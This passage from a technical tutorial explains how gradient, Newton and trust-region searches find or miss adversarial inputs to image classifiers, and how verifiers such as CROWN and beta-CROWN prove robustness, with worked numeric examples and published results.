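An attacker can't check in advance that the theorem applies, because μ and the permitted starting distance depend on a point the search has not found yet. The theorem covers maxima and saddle points as well as minima, and it does not compare the margin at x* with the margin anywhere else.

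### How the basic method fails

From x = 0, the same method never finds the violation. The slope there is 2 and the curvature is −2, so the step is +1. At x = 1 the slope and curvature are both 1, so the step is −1 and the search returns to 0. It alternates forever between these two points, where the margins are 4 and 5.25, and misses the adversarial inputs that fill about an eighth of the interval. Small changes to the starting point do not help. A search from 0.1 goes to 1.014, 0.080, 1.009 and 0.052, and settles into the same cycle.

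The step from 0 goes uphill because the model there curves downwards, so its stationary point is a maximum. In general, the margin's initial rate of change along the Newton step is −gᵀH⁻¹g. This is negative when H has only positive eigenvalues, but it can be positive otherwise.

With two inputs, the search can also converge to a saddle point. If h(x, y) = 1 + x² − y², the quadratic model is exact and Newton's method reaches the saddle point at (0, 0) in one step from any starting point. A search that starts at (0, 0.9), where the margin is 0.19, moves away from the adversarial input at (0, 1) and stops at (0, 0), where the margin is 1.

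Without a globalisation strategy, Newton's method can diverge even on a convex function. For √(1 + x²), the Newton step takes x to −x³. The method converges from any starting point between −1 and 1, but from 1.1 it goes to −1.33, then 2.36, then −13.1.

The Newton step is undefined where the Hessian is singular (has no inverse), and it can be very large near such a point. In the first example, the curvature is zero at about 0.816, and a search from 0.82 jumps to −52. Moving the point back to the edge of the permitted region would keep the search inside it but would not break the cycle between 0 and 1, since both points are permitted.

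### Three repairs

A line search chooses how far to move along a given direction d. It tries a step length t and accepts it only if the margin falls by enough:

h(x + td) ≤ h(x) + c · t · gᵀd,

where c is a small constant such as 0.0001. If the test fails, it tries a shorter step. Gradient descent with this rule solves the example from 0. Its first full step lands on −2, where the margin is exactly 0, which already counts as a failure of the network. From there it halves the step three times, reaches −1.75 with a margin of −0.218, and closes in on −1.769.

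Fixing Newton's method here requires changing the direction as well as adding a line search. The Newton direction from 0 points to the right, and the margin is above 4 at every point up to the full step, so shortening the step never helps.

Hessian modification does this by adding a positive number λ to the curvature in every direction, which gives the step −(H + λI)⁻¹g, where I is the identity matrix. In the example, λ = 3 changes the curvature at 0 from −2 to 1, and the step becomes −2. This moves the search to −2, where the curvature is already positive, and ordinary Newton steps then complete the search.

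A trust-region method leaves the Hessian unchanged and limits the length of the step. It minimises the model within a radius Δ of the current point, then compares the predicted fall in the margin with the actual fall. It enlarges the radius if the prediction was good and shrinks it if the prediction was poor. At 0, the model is 4 + 2s − s², and with Δ = 1 its lowest point is at s = −1. The model predicts a fall of 3 and the margin actually falls by 2.75, so the method accepts the step and enlarges the radius. The next step would overshoot to −4, but it is stopped at −2, the edge of the permitted region, and the search converges from there.

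Kohler, Adolphs and Lucchi (2019), in *Adaptive norms for deep learning with regularized Newton methods*, train neural networks with trust-region methods and give the same reasons: pure Newton steps may go uphill, move towards saddle points or be impossible to compute.

### What "globally convergent" means

Optimisation researchers call a Newton-type method with a globalisation strategy "globally convergent", where "global" refers to the choice of starting point. The documentation of NLopt, a library of optimisation programs, defines this as finding some local minimum from any permitted start and describes the term as confusing.

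Many of the theorems guarantee only a stationary point. In the forum thread *Ipopt's "local" optimum can be very substandard*, a user learns that the solver Ipopt modifies the problem where the curvature is negative instead of following the curve downward, so it does not detect that it has started at a local maximum. For example, if a solver of this kind minimises the margin h(x) = 1 − x² starting from x = 0, it finds a slope of zero and stops, although the margin is negative wherever |x| > 1.

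Stronger methods use negative curvature to escape saddle points. Kohler and colleagues summarise their worst-case step counts on smooth functions. A basic trust-region method needs a number of steps proportional to 1/ε² to bring the gradient's length below ε, while cubic regularisation, a related method, needs a number proportional to 1/ε^1.5. Either method takes up to about 1/ε³ steps to ensure that no curvature is below −ε. None of these bounds concerns how low the margin is at the point reached.

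A small change to the example shows what this leaves open. Raise the margin by 1 everywhere, then cut a narrow dip at 1.5:

h(x) = x⁴/4 − x² + 2x + 5 − 8e^(−1000(x − 1.5)²).

The margin at 1.5 is now about −0.98. The repaired methods still move left from 0, where the dip lowers the margin by less than 10⁻⁹⁰⁰, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. They finish at −1.769 with a margin of 0.78, a slope of zero and a curvature of 7.4. With zero slope and positive curvature, this point is a local minimum, but the search has missed the violation at 1.5, as gradient descent missed the spike in the piecewise linear example.

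### ReLU margins have no curvature

A ReLU network's margin is piecewise linear, so its Hessian is zero within each piece and does not exist on the boundaries between pieces. The Newton step is therefore undefined everywhere.

When H is zero, the repairs still give a step, but they reduce to methods that don't use curvature. The modified Newton step becomes −g/λ, which is gradient descent. The trust-region model becomes linear, and its minimum in a box of radius Δ is at −Δ · sign(g), which is the PGD step with a rule for choosing its size.

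One way to use a linear model more ambitiously is to aim directly for the boundary where h = 0. Newton's method for solving equations does this in one dimension with the step −h(x)/h′(x). With many inputs, the shortest move that brings the linear model to zero is

s = −h(x) · g / ‖g‖².

DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2016) repeats a step of this kind, each time towards the wrong class whose boundary appears nearest. If the current linear piece extends to that boundary, one step is enough to reach it.

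This kind of search finds the violation in the first example immediately, since the step from 0 is −4/2 and lands on −2. It can also cycle. Newton's method for minimising h is the same calculation as solving h′ = 0, so if the margin were x³ − 2x + 2, repeated linearisation from 0 would alternate between 0 and 1 and never reach −2, where the margin is −2. The search also fails to converge when the margin is positive everywhere, because there is no solution to find, so failure to converge does not show whether a violation exists.

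Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018), in *Trust Region Based Adversarial Attack on Neural Networks*, thought that DeepFool relied too much on its linear model and so overestimated how much an image must change. Their attack enlarges the trust region if the ratio of actual to predicted change in the margin is above 0.9, and shrinks it if the ratio is below 0.5. They dropped the Hessian for ReLU networks because it is zero.

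They compared four attacks on 50,000 photographs from the ImageNet collection and ran each until the network's accuracy fell below 0.1%. One was the Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimises the size of the change to the image plus a penalty for failing to alter the network's answer. The figures give the length of the change as a percentage of the length of the image.

| Attack | VGG-16, average | VGG-16, largest | ResNet-50, average | ResNet-50, largest |
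|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.14 | 4.4 | 0.17 | 3.0 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.16 | 1.1 | 0.19 | 1.1 |
| Trust region, fixed radius | 0.12 | 1.2 | 0.13 | 1.5 |
| Trust region, adaptive radius | 0.12 | 3.8 | 0.14 | 2.3 |

The averages are close, but the largest changes differ by up to a factor of four. DeepFool needed a change of 4.4% to fool VGG-16 on one image, while the Carlini–Wagner attack never needed more than 1.1%. That image therefore had an adversarial input at most a quarter as far away as the one DeepFool found, unless it was one of the few on which the Carlini–Wagner attack failed. A developer who used only DeepFool would have thought the image safe against changes of 4%.

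The adaptive radius, which is the globalisation strategy, did worse on the hardest images than a radius the researchers tuned by hand. They attributed this to leaving its thresholds at their defaults. The main advantage of their attack was its speed, about 1 second per image on ResNet-50 compared with 27 seconds for Carlini–Wagner.

ReLU's second derivative is zero almost everywhere, so Yao and colleagues replaced it with Swish, a smooth function of similar shape, to test whether curvature information helps. They attacked two such networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with and without the Hessian. AlexNet's accuracy was 4.1% with the Hessian and 5.5% without it after four steps, and 0.44% and 0.46% after ten. The gain from the Hessian was small, and each step that used it required considerably more computation.

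### Curvature from the loss

Attackers can also obtain curvature from a ReLU network by measuring failure with a smooth loss on top of the scores. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which increases as the probability the network gives to the correct class decreases. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018), in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, worked out what its curvature looks like. Within a linear piece, the Hessian of the loss with respect to the image is

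H = JᵀSJ,

where J contains the slopes of the scores and S contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores. The curvature is never negative, and its rank is at most the number of classes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values but only ten classes, so the loss has no curvature in at least 3,062 independent directions.

An attacker wants to increase the loss, but the ordinary Newton step −H⁻¹g moves towards the minimum of the local quadratic model. Yao and colleagues reversed its sign and compared the resulting attacks with gradient attacks of the same size. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 79.5% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 15.3% under the one-step sign attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, to 4.5% under ten such steps, and to 29.6% under the sign attack that used H⁻¹g. When Yao and colleagues limited the Euclidean length of the change, accuracy fell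 to 12.4% under the gradient attack and 22.9% under the Hessian attack.

They considered the second-order attacks good on MNIST, but even there the one-step versions were weaker than their gradient-based counterparts against the original network. The sign attack reduced accuracy to 60% when it used the gradient, but only to 82% when it used the Hessian.

They suggested that the low rank of the Hessian caused numerical trouble, and that raising the loss is a poor substitute for moving towards the decision boundary. The formula is also badly suited to maximisation. Suppose the loss rises equally steeply in two directions, with a curvature of 1 in the first and 10 in the second. The best step of limited length goes further in the second direction, because the slope increases faster there. Multiplying by H⁻¹ divides each slope by its curvature, so the step goes ten times as far in the first.

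*Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses the same direction but reports much better results. It avoids computing H by approximating H⁻¹g as a combination of g, Hg, H²g and so on, and estimates each product with the Hessian from the difference between two gradients. The paper tests this attack on adversarially trained networks. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD, accuracy was 42.9% under a 20-step PGD attack, 40.6% under AutoAttack (a standard package of four attacks) and 38.2% under the paper's attack.

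The comparison with PGD is uneven. Qian and colleagues say their attack needs fewer than four iterations, but at the precision they recommend, it uses between 65 and 117 directions per iteration on CIFAR-10, each requiring another gradient. Four iterations therefore require at least 260 gradients, while PGD uses 20. Within one linear piece, about ten directions should be enough because the Hessian has low rank. The extra ones may come from rounding errors or from crossing kinks, in which case the method is measuring something other than the Hessian.

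The second-order attack was also not the strongest on every network. On a network trained with a second-order defence called SOAR, accuracy was 35.5% under the second-order attack and 19.7% under AutoAttack. On the network trained against the second-order attack itself, the figures were 49.3% and 46.0%. Testing either network with the second-order attack alone would have overestimated its robustness.

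In *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) attacked MNIST networks trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, using changes of up to 4.0 in Euclidean length. One network's accuracy was 92.8% under ordinary PGD and 0% under their attack. For a network trained with another method, TRADES, the figures were 91.7% and 3.2%.

They reasoned that adversarial training had made the loss almost flat around each image, so the gradient had become uninformative and an attacker should follow the direction of greatest curvature. They implemented a simpler attack, PGD with the gradient averaged over random noise added to the image. At an image x with noise d, the gradient is approximately g + Hd, where g is the gradient at x and H is the Hessian. The term Hd averages to zero because d and −d are equally likely, so averaging removes the Hessian. The attack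 follows the gradient of a smoothed version of the loss, which can still slope where the loss itself is flat.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that changes of length 4.0 are large. With a limit of 2.0, the attack still reduced accuracy to 41%. They did not see the same effect on CIFAR-10, and when changes were limited per pixel, as in training, their attack lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point more than PGD did. Even so, PGD's failure to find adversarial inputs within length 4.0 had suggested that 92.8% of the images were robust, when every image had an adversarial input or was already misclassified.

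### Estimating curvature from gradients

Even when a Hessian exists, storing it can be impractical. *LP-BFGS Attack* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2022) calculated that the Hessian for one colour image of 256 by 256 pixels would need 144 gigabytes. Quasi-Newton methods build an approximation B of the Hessian from gradients they have already computed. If a step s changed the gradient by y, the BFGS method updates B so that Bs = y. L-BFGS saves memory by keeping only the most recent pairs of s and y.

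In their L-BFGS attack, Szegedy and colleagues minimised the loss for their chosen wrong class plus a constant times the size of the change to the input. The constant sets the balance between a smaller change and a better chance of success, so a search that fails with one value may succeed with another.

BFGS can also work on piecewise linear functions, although they have no curvature within a piece. Its line search usually applies the Wolfe conditions, which require a sufficient decrease in the function and a less negative slope along the search direction. The slope is constant within a piece, so the step must cross a kink. BFGS then estimates the curvature along the step by dividing the change in slope by the step's length. On |x|, a step from −1 to 0.5 changes the slope from −1 to 1, so the estimate is 2/1.5, or about 1.3.

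Semismooth Newton methods solve equations whose functions are continuous but not differentiable everywhere. At a kink, they use the derivative from one of the neighbouring pieces. They suit the equation h(x) = 0 because a ReLU margin is continuous, but they do not directly suit the search for a stationary point, since the margin's gradient jumps from piece to piece. Their fast convergence is local, so they too need a globalisation strategy to work from distant starting points.

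Zhang and colleagues made full BFGS practical by changing only a limited number of influential pixels. If the search fails, changing other pixels might still produce an adversarial input. They also replaced each pixel value x by a new variable w, with x = ½(tanh w + 1), so that x always stays between 0 and 1. The slope with respect to w is the slope with respect to x multiplied by 2x(1 − x), which is about 0.002 for a nearly black pixel with value 0.001. A stopping rule may therefore end the search as if it had reached a stationary point, even though making the pixel brighter would still lower the margin.

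### Stopping at a stationary point

Most attacks stop after a fixed number of steps, whether or not the search has converged. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, tested how much this matters for AutoAttack by letting two of its attacks run for up to 500 steps on 88 CIFAR-10 images and up to 1,000 steps on 85 images from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The searches often found their best point after AutoAttack's default limit, and the number of steps they needed varied greatly from image to image. Some had probably not finished even at the higher limits.

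Liang and colleagues proposed PWCF, a solver that tests whether it has finished. It uses sequential quadratic programming with BFGS (BFGS-SQP). At each step it minimises a quadratic model subject to linear approximations of the constraints. BFGS estimates the curvature for this model, and a line search sets the step length. PWCF combines thousands of separate pixel limits into a few constraints that are not differentiable everywhere. It runs briefly from each of ten random starting points, then continues from the most promising one.

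The solver's stopping rule draws on gradient sampling to recognise minima at kinks. The rule checks whether a weighted average of gradients from nearby points is close to zero. Near the minimum of |x|, the gradients 1 and −1 average to zero even though neither is small. PWCF stops when the size of the averaged gradient and the constraint violation are both below set tolerances. If it reaches its step limit first, the user can see that the search is unfinished and run it for longer.

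The tolerance must be chosen carefully because the scale of a network's scores is arbitrary. Multiplying every score by 0.001 leaves all the network's answers unchanged but divides every gradient of the margin by 1,000. A search could then pass the same stationarity test far from any local minimum.

Liang and colleagues compared the solver with APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its step size automatically. They ran both methods with two objectives, cross-entropy and the margin. The table shows the percentage of images still classified correctly when each pixel value could change by at most 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and 0.016 for ImageNet-100.

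| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.81 | 75.04 |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 69.44 | 46.78 |
| APGD, margin | 67.71 | 47.54 |
| PWCF, cross-entropy | 88.71 | 73.92 |
| PWCF, margin | 68.20 | 47.72 |
| All four combined | 67.26 | 45.12 |

With the margin as its objective, PWCF did almost as well as APGD, though it could take about ten times as long. With cross-entropy, it found very few adversarial inputs. On ImageNet-100, it found them for only 1.1% of the images, while the four searches together found them for 29.9%. Some of the cross-entropy runs may have reached their step limit, but the solver missed nearly all the adversarial inputs that the other searches found, despite its proper line search and principled stopping rule.

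On CIFAR-10, adding both PWCF searches to the two APGD searches lowered accuracy only from 67.33% to 67.26%. This agreement between different solvers makes it less likely that the remaining images have adversarial inputs that are easy to reach, but it is weaker evidence against narrow violations like the dip at 1.5.

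## When a local method does give a proof

A local search can lead to a proof in two ways. It can combine the values and gradients it computes with a limit on how the margin behaves across the whole permitted region. Or it can use gradients to improve a lower bound on the margin instead of searching over inputs. In the second case, a search that stops early or gets stuck produces a weaker but still valid bound.

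### Limits on slope and curvature

If h has Lipschitz constant L, evaluating h once at x rules out adversarial inputs closer to x than h(x)/L, with no search. The hard part is finding an L that is valid everywhere and small enough to be useful.

The spike example, h(x) = 1 + 0.2x − 30t(x), has a margin of 1 at x = 0, and its nearest adversarial input is about 0.84 away. Its slope reaches 30.2 on one side of the tent, so the certified radius is only 1/30.2, or 0.033. A quick estimate of L from the weights reduces the radius to 0.008, because it adds the largest slopes that the four ReLUs could contribute, 0.2 + 30 + 60 + 30 = 120.2, without accounting for their partial cancellation.

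A limit on the slope over only part of the region can be much tighter. For x between −1 and 0.80, the three ReLUs that form the tent are always off, so the slope is exactly 0.2 and the margin is at least 0.8. This limit comes from the weights and offsets of the ReLUs, not from the slope that a search measures at 0.

For deep networks, a common way to obtain L is to multiply together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, describe this product as loose and work with a limit on the curvature instead. Suppose that the curvature is at most K in size in every direction, and let g be the gradient at x₀. On a straight path away from x₀, the margin at first falls at a rate of at most ‖g‖, and this rate can grow by at most K per unit of distance. For every x within a distance r of x₀, therefore,

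h(x) ≥ h(x₀) − ‖g‖r − ½Kr².

With a margin of 1, a gradient of length 0.5 and K = 2, the bound at r = 0.5 is 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5, which proves that there is no adversarial input within that distance. At r = 1 the bound is 1 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which does not rule one out. The bound reaches zero at a radius of about 0.78, and the method gives no proof beyond that.

The negative bound does not show that an adversarial input exists. The functions 1 − 0.5x − x² and 1 − 0.5x have the same value and slope at 0 and are consistent with K = 2, but their margins at x = 1 are −0.5 and 0.5 respectively.

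### Making the problem convex

If the margin is convex, descent finds its global minimum, and the gradient at the end point proves that the minimum is global, because a convex function never falls below its tangents. A ReLU network with one hidden layer has a convex margin if every ReLU contributes to it with a positive weight, but in trained networks these weights are usually both positive and negative.

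Singla and Feizi use a curvature limit to replace a non-convex problem with a convex one. To bound the lowest margin within a distance ρ of x₀, they choose a number η ≥ 0 and minimise

h(x) + (η/2)(‖x − x₀‖² − ρ²)

over all x. This expression is a Lagrangian, which replaces a constraint with a charge for breaking it. The added term is never positive inside the ball, so the minimum of the whole expression is never above the lowest margin in the ball. The term also adds η to the curvature in every direction. If the margin's own curvature is never below −K, choosing η ≥ K makes the expression convex, and descent reaches its global minimum.

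One example is the function h(x) = x⁴/4 − x² + 2x + 4, on which Newton's method alternated between 0 and 1. Its curvature is 3x² − 2, which is never below −2. With x₀ = 0, ρ = 1 and η = 3, the expression becomes x⁴/4 + x²/2 + 2x + 2.5. Starting from 0, Newton's method now goes to −2, −1.38, −1.08 and −1.005, and converges to −1, where the expression has its minimum of 1.25. The margin is therefore at least 1.25 everywhere between −1 and 1.

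An unfinished search can also give a proof if we subtract an upper bound on how far the value could still fall. If the curvature of an expression is at least c everywhere, its value at any point exceeds its minimum by at most the squared length of the gradient at that point divided by 2c. Here c = 1. At −1.08 the value is 1.264 and this bound is 0.062, so the margin is at least 1.20.

The final bound of 1.25 is exact, because the added term is zero at −1 and the margin there is also 1.25. Singla and Feizi prove in general that if the minimum lies at distance ρ, it is the worst input in the ball. This condition fails for the same function with ρ = 2. The best permitted η is then 2, which gives a bound of −1.89, while the lowest margin is −0.22. If the margin were 1 higher everywhere, its lowest value would be 0.78 and the property would hold, but the bound would still be negative, at −0.89.

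In a network with one hidden layer, K can be calculated from the weights and the largest second derivative of the activation function. With more layers, the calculation again multiplies the layers' stretching factors, so K can become very large. Singla and Feizi tested networks with 1,024 sigmoid units per hidden layer on MNIST. After ordinary training, the average certified radius was 0.485 for two-layer networks and 0.0045 for four-layer ones. When they added a penalty on K during training, the averages rose to 0.85 and 1.05, and the four-layer network's accuracy on unaltered images fell from 98.4% to 97.4%. Adversarial training with PGD did not keep the curvature small. The method needs smooth activation functions, because no finite K can bound the sudden change of slope at a ReLU's kink.

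For some smooth networks and small radii, even an ordinary attack on inputs gives a proof. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, show this for networks with one hidden layer and input changes of limited Euclidean length. Each step of the attack moves to the point at distance r from x₀ in the worst direction according to the current gradient. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most K and r is below ‖g‖/2K, the attack always converges to the global minimum.

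With ‖g‖ = 0.5 and K = 2, as before, the theorem covers radii below 0.125. At r = 0.1, the bound on the attack's distance from the worst input shrinks by a third with every step. Suppose the margin at x₀ is 0.055. The curvature certificate gives 0.055 − 0.05 − 0.01 = −0.005, which is inconclusive. But if the attack converges to a positive margin, the ball contains no adversarial input. Dvijotham and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's assumptions are strong and exclude most practical networks.

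### Proving that a box contains no root

Interval Newton methods replace the slope at one point with an interval that contains every slope in a box. In one dimension, let h be the margin and m the midpoint of the box. By the mean value theorem, any root of h in the box must equal m − h(m)/s for some slope s in the interval. If all of these points lie outside the box, the box contains no root. Since h is continuous, a positive margin at m then proves that the margin is positive throughout the box.

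On the interval from −1 to 0, interval arithmetic shows that the slope of the quartic above, x³ − 2x + 2, lies between 1 and 4. The margin at the midpoint is 2.77, so any root in this interval would have to lie between −0.5 − 2.77/1 = −3.27 and −0.5 − 2.77/4 = −1.19, which is outside the interval. From 0 to 1, the slope is between 0 and 3, and any root would have to be at −1.09 or below, again outside the interval. This proves that the margin is positive from −1 to 1, which includes the points 0 and 1 between which the ordinary method cycles.

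With many inputs, h(x) = 0 is a single equation in many unknowns. Interval Newton methods usually need as many equations as unknowns, so one would apply them to ∇h(x) = 0 instead. This can prove that a box contains no stationary point, so the lowest margin in the box lies on its boundary. The slope and curvature intervals widen with larger boxes and deeper networks, so a large region has to be split into many small boxes, whose number can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

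### Searching for a bound instead of an input

The margin h(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.6x + 0.1, for x between −1 and 1, has its minimum at x = 0, where it equals 0.1. A search over inputs would get close to this point but would not by itself prove that the margin is positive everywhere. Because the function is convex, a tangent line that stays positive over the whole interval would prove it. But PyTorch sets the slope of ReLU to 0 at x = 0, which gives the line 0.1 − 0.6x, and this falls to −0.5 at x = 1.

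A better line is available because ReLU(x) ≥ αx for any α between 0 and 1. Replacing the ReLU by αx gives

h(x) ≥ 0.1 + (α − 0.6)x ≥ 0.1 − |α − 0.6|.

Gradient ascent can now raise this bound by changing α. Starting from α = 0 with steps of 0.2, it produces the following values.

| α | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.2 | −0.3 |
| 0.4 | −0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 |

The last value proves that the network has no adversarial input. The first three are also valid bounds but are too low to decide the question. Another step would overshoot to α = 0.8 and give −0.1, which is also valid. Stopping the search over α in the wrong place makes the bound too low and at worst misses a proof, whereas the same error in a search over inputs makes the reported margin too high, so the network looks safer than it is. Anyone can check the proof from the final α without knowing how the search found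 it.

Dvijotham and colleagues derive bounds of this kind for feedforward networks with any activation function. They let the quantities in different layers vary independently and charge for any disagreement between them. In the example, let z be the number that enters the ReLU, allow it to differ from x, and charge μ per unit of difference:

ReLU(z) − 0.6x + 0.1 + μ(x − z).

When the network runs, z equals x and the penalty is zero. The lowest penalised margin over independent choices of x and z is therefore at most the lowest true margin. It is easy to compute because x and z appear in separate terms. For μ between 0 and 1 it is 0.1 − |μ − 0.6|, so μ plays the same role as α did. A poor choice such as μ = 1.5 gives −1.3, which is still a valid lower bound.

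A real network has one such multiplier for each quantity passed between layers. Finding the best multipliers is a convex optimisation problem, so a gradient method cannot get stuck at a local optimum that is worse than the global one. Every choice of multipliers gives a valid bound, called a dual bound, so the user can stop the computation at any time. For ReLU networks, the best dual bound equals the minimum of a linear program in which each ReLU may take any value within a triangle around its graph.

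### How α,β-CROWN bounds a whole network

CROWN, a fast method for bounding a network's outputs, first finds limits l and u on the input z to each ReLU. If l and u have the same sign, the ReLU is always on or always off and needs no approximation. Otherwise it is unstable, and CROWN bounds it between two straight lines. The lower line is αz, and the upper line joins the ReLU's values at l and u. CROWN then works backwards from the output, replacing each unstable ReLU with whichever line makes the margin smaller. This gives a linear function of the network's input that never exceeds the margin, and its minimum over a box has a simple formula.

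This already improves on interval arithmetic. In the original toy network, s = x₁ + x₂ lies between −4 and 4, and the margin is 5 − ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s). The upper lines for the two ReLUs are (s + 4)/2 and (4 − s)/2, which add up to 4. The margin is therefore at least 1, which is its true minimum. Interval arithmetic gave a lower bound of −3.

*Fast and Complete* adjusts the values of α, of which there can be thousands, by gradient ascent. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) also adjusts the parameters behind the limits l and u. The combined problem is not convex, so the ascent may stop at a poor local optimum. Wang and colleagues point out that the result is still sound, because every permitted setting gives a valid bound.

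### The relaxation gap

Even the best setting can leave the bound negative on a robust network. Consider the margin

h(x) = 0.3 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x),

again for x between −1 and 1. The two ReLUs cancel, so the margin is 0.3 everywhere. A verifier that approximates them separately replaces the first by αx and the second by (x + 1)/2, which gives a bound of −0.2 − |α − 0.5|. Its highest value is −0.2, and no amount of gradient ascent will improve it. The difference of 0.5 between this bound and the true minimum is the relaxation gap. It arises because the relaxation lets two identical ReLUs take different values at the same input.

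A verifier that stops at this point has to return "unknown". If the constant were −0.05 instead of 0.3, every input would be adversarial, and the best bound would also be negative, at −0.55. We therefore can't tell from a negative bound whether the margin is ever negative.

Branch and bound closes the gap by splitting the problem into cases. It picks an unstable ReLU and computes separate bounds for the inputs that turn the ReLU on and those that turn it off. In the example, both ReLUs equal x when x ≥ 0 and both are zero when x < 0, so the bound is 0.3 in each case. On larger networks, the verifier discards every case with a positive bound and splits the others again. The property is proved once no cases remain. After the verifier has split every unstable ReLU, the margin is linear in each remaining case and the bound is exact, so the method is complete. However, n unstable ReLUs can produce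 up to 2ⁿ cases.

Each split adds a condition that the bound must take into account. In the earlier example, ReLU(x) − 0.6x + 0.1, the margin in the case x ≥ 0 is 0.4x + 0.1. CROWN would minimise this over the whole interval and obtain −0.3 at x = −1, which is outside this case. With a single input, one could shorten the interval to exclude such points. In a network, however, the condition that a hidden ReLU is on usually cuts the box along a sloping or bent surface, so limits on individual pixels cannot express it.

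Wang and colleagues add a parameter β ≥ 0 for each split. When x ≥ 0, subtracting βx can only lower the margin, so

h(x) ≥ 0.1 + (0.4 − β)x ≥ 0.1 − |0.4 − β|.

The second inequality holds over the whole interval, so the simple formula for a box still applies. Ascent from β = 0 in steps of 0.2 gives bounds of −0.3, −0.1 and 0.1. If the conditions in a case contradict one another, raising the β values can increase the bound without limit, which shows that the case is empty. Earlier verifiers that relied on CROWN needed a separate linear program to recognise such cases.

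On three CIFAR-10 networks with 100 properties each, Wang and colleagues' verifier left 3%, 2% and 0% of the properties undecided after an hour. An older branch-and-bound verifier that solved a linear program for each case left 36%, 49% and 39% undecided. For the first network, Wang and colleagues' verifier examined about 208,000 cases per property on average.

They also stopped the verifier early and counted the images it had certified by then. The table gives percentages of 1,000 images for three networks. The last column is an upper limit on the share of robust images, since it excludes only those that the network misclassified or for which PGD found adversarial inputs.

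| Network | CROWN, no splitting | β-CROWN with splitting | Upper limit from PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | 15.8 | 72.7 | 73.2 |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 42.1 | 51.6 | 55.0 |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 24.1 | 24.8 | 24.8 |

For the residual network, the proofs cover every image for which PGD found no adversarial input. For the large convolutional network, 3.4% of images remain unknown, because PGD found no adversarial input and the verifier found no proof. The unknown share was larger on some adversarially trained networks. On one such CIFAR-10 network, β-CROWN certified 46.5% of 200 images, while the upper limit from PGD was 65%.

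### What input searches contribute to a verifier

Verifiers also run attacks on inputs, which can find violations quickly and help organise the search for a proof. *Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019) describes Charon, a verifier that starts with PGD. If PGD finds an adversarial input, Charon reports it and stops. Otherwise it attempts a proof by abstract interpretation, which encloses all possible values in a simple shape and follows that shape through the network. If that also fails, Charon splits the input region in two and repeats the process on each part.

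Charon uses PGD's end point to choose the kind of shape and where to cut. It bases these choices on the margin and the size of the gradient at that point, the point's distance from the centre of the region, and the region's average width. A low margin, for instance, suggests a more precise shape will be needed. Anderson and colleagues tuned these choices automatically on 12 problems from the ACAS Xu aircraft system. A misleading end point can waste time but cannot produce a false proof, because the proof comes entirely from the abstract interpretation.

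However, if the region contains an adversarial input that PGD keeps missing, Charon might go on cutting the region forever, because no proof can succeed on a part that contains that input. Anderson and colleagues avoid this by accepting any point with a margin of at most a small number δ as a counterexample. Once the part around a true violation is small enough, every margin in it is below δ, so PGD succeeds wherever it stops. As a result, Charon may reject a robust network whose margin comes within δ of zero.

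Charon found violations in 123 of 585 test problems in which an attacker could brighten the lighter pixels of an image. Katz and colleagues' verifier, Reluplex, found one, and ReluVal, another verifier without a gradient attack, found none.

In *E-Globe* (2026), Li, Kazi and colleagues replace PGD with a general-purpose local solver. They write the input to each unstable ReLU as p − q, where p and q are nonnegative and their product is zero. At least one must then be zero, so p is exactly the ReLU's output. Any point that satisfies these conditions corresponds to a real run of the network, so its margin is an upper bound on the minimum margin. β-CROWN supplies the lower bounds. The verifier stops when the bounds settle the sign of the minimum or differ by less than a chosen ε, so Li and colleagues classify it as formally incomplete.

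The solver's end point also shows which ReLUs are on and off there, and the verifier prioritises splits that match this pattern. If no unstable ReLU is at its kink and a standard regularity condition holds, the end point is provably the lowest point of its own linear piece, but there can be exponentially many other pieces.

On 100 CIFAR-10 images with changes of up to 0.03, the solver's upper bounds were on average 0.003 above the true minimum, compared with 0.204 for PGD. The comparison favours the solver, which could take up to 30 seconds on problems where PGD took about 0.002 seconds. Li and colleagues also count PGD as providing no upper bound whenever it fails to find an adversarial input, although the margin at any point PGD visits is an upper bound.

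The published pseudocode contains an error that could produce a false proof. After a split, it sets the lower bound for the whole region to the largest bound found so far. If one half has a bound of 0.2 and the other a bound of −0.3, only −0.3 is valid for the whole region. The pseudocode would record 0.2, and the verifier could then report the network as safe without proving that the second half is safe.

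### A non-convex search with a checkable result

Stronger relaxations can prove robustness with less splitting, but they take a lot of computation to solve. In *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, Chiu and Zhang (2023) solve one with a local method, even though the problem is not convex.

The relaxation is based on the fact that a = ReLU(z) is the only number that satisfies a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a(a − z) = 0. It replaces each input and each ReLU output with a vector of r numbers, applies the inequalities to the first coordinates, and replaces the product in the equation with a dot product. With r = 1, this is the original problem. With r = 2, a ReLU whose input is (0, 1) may output (0.5, 0.5), since the dot product of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) is zero. The first coordinate of the output is 0.5, where a real ReLU with input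 0 would give 0.

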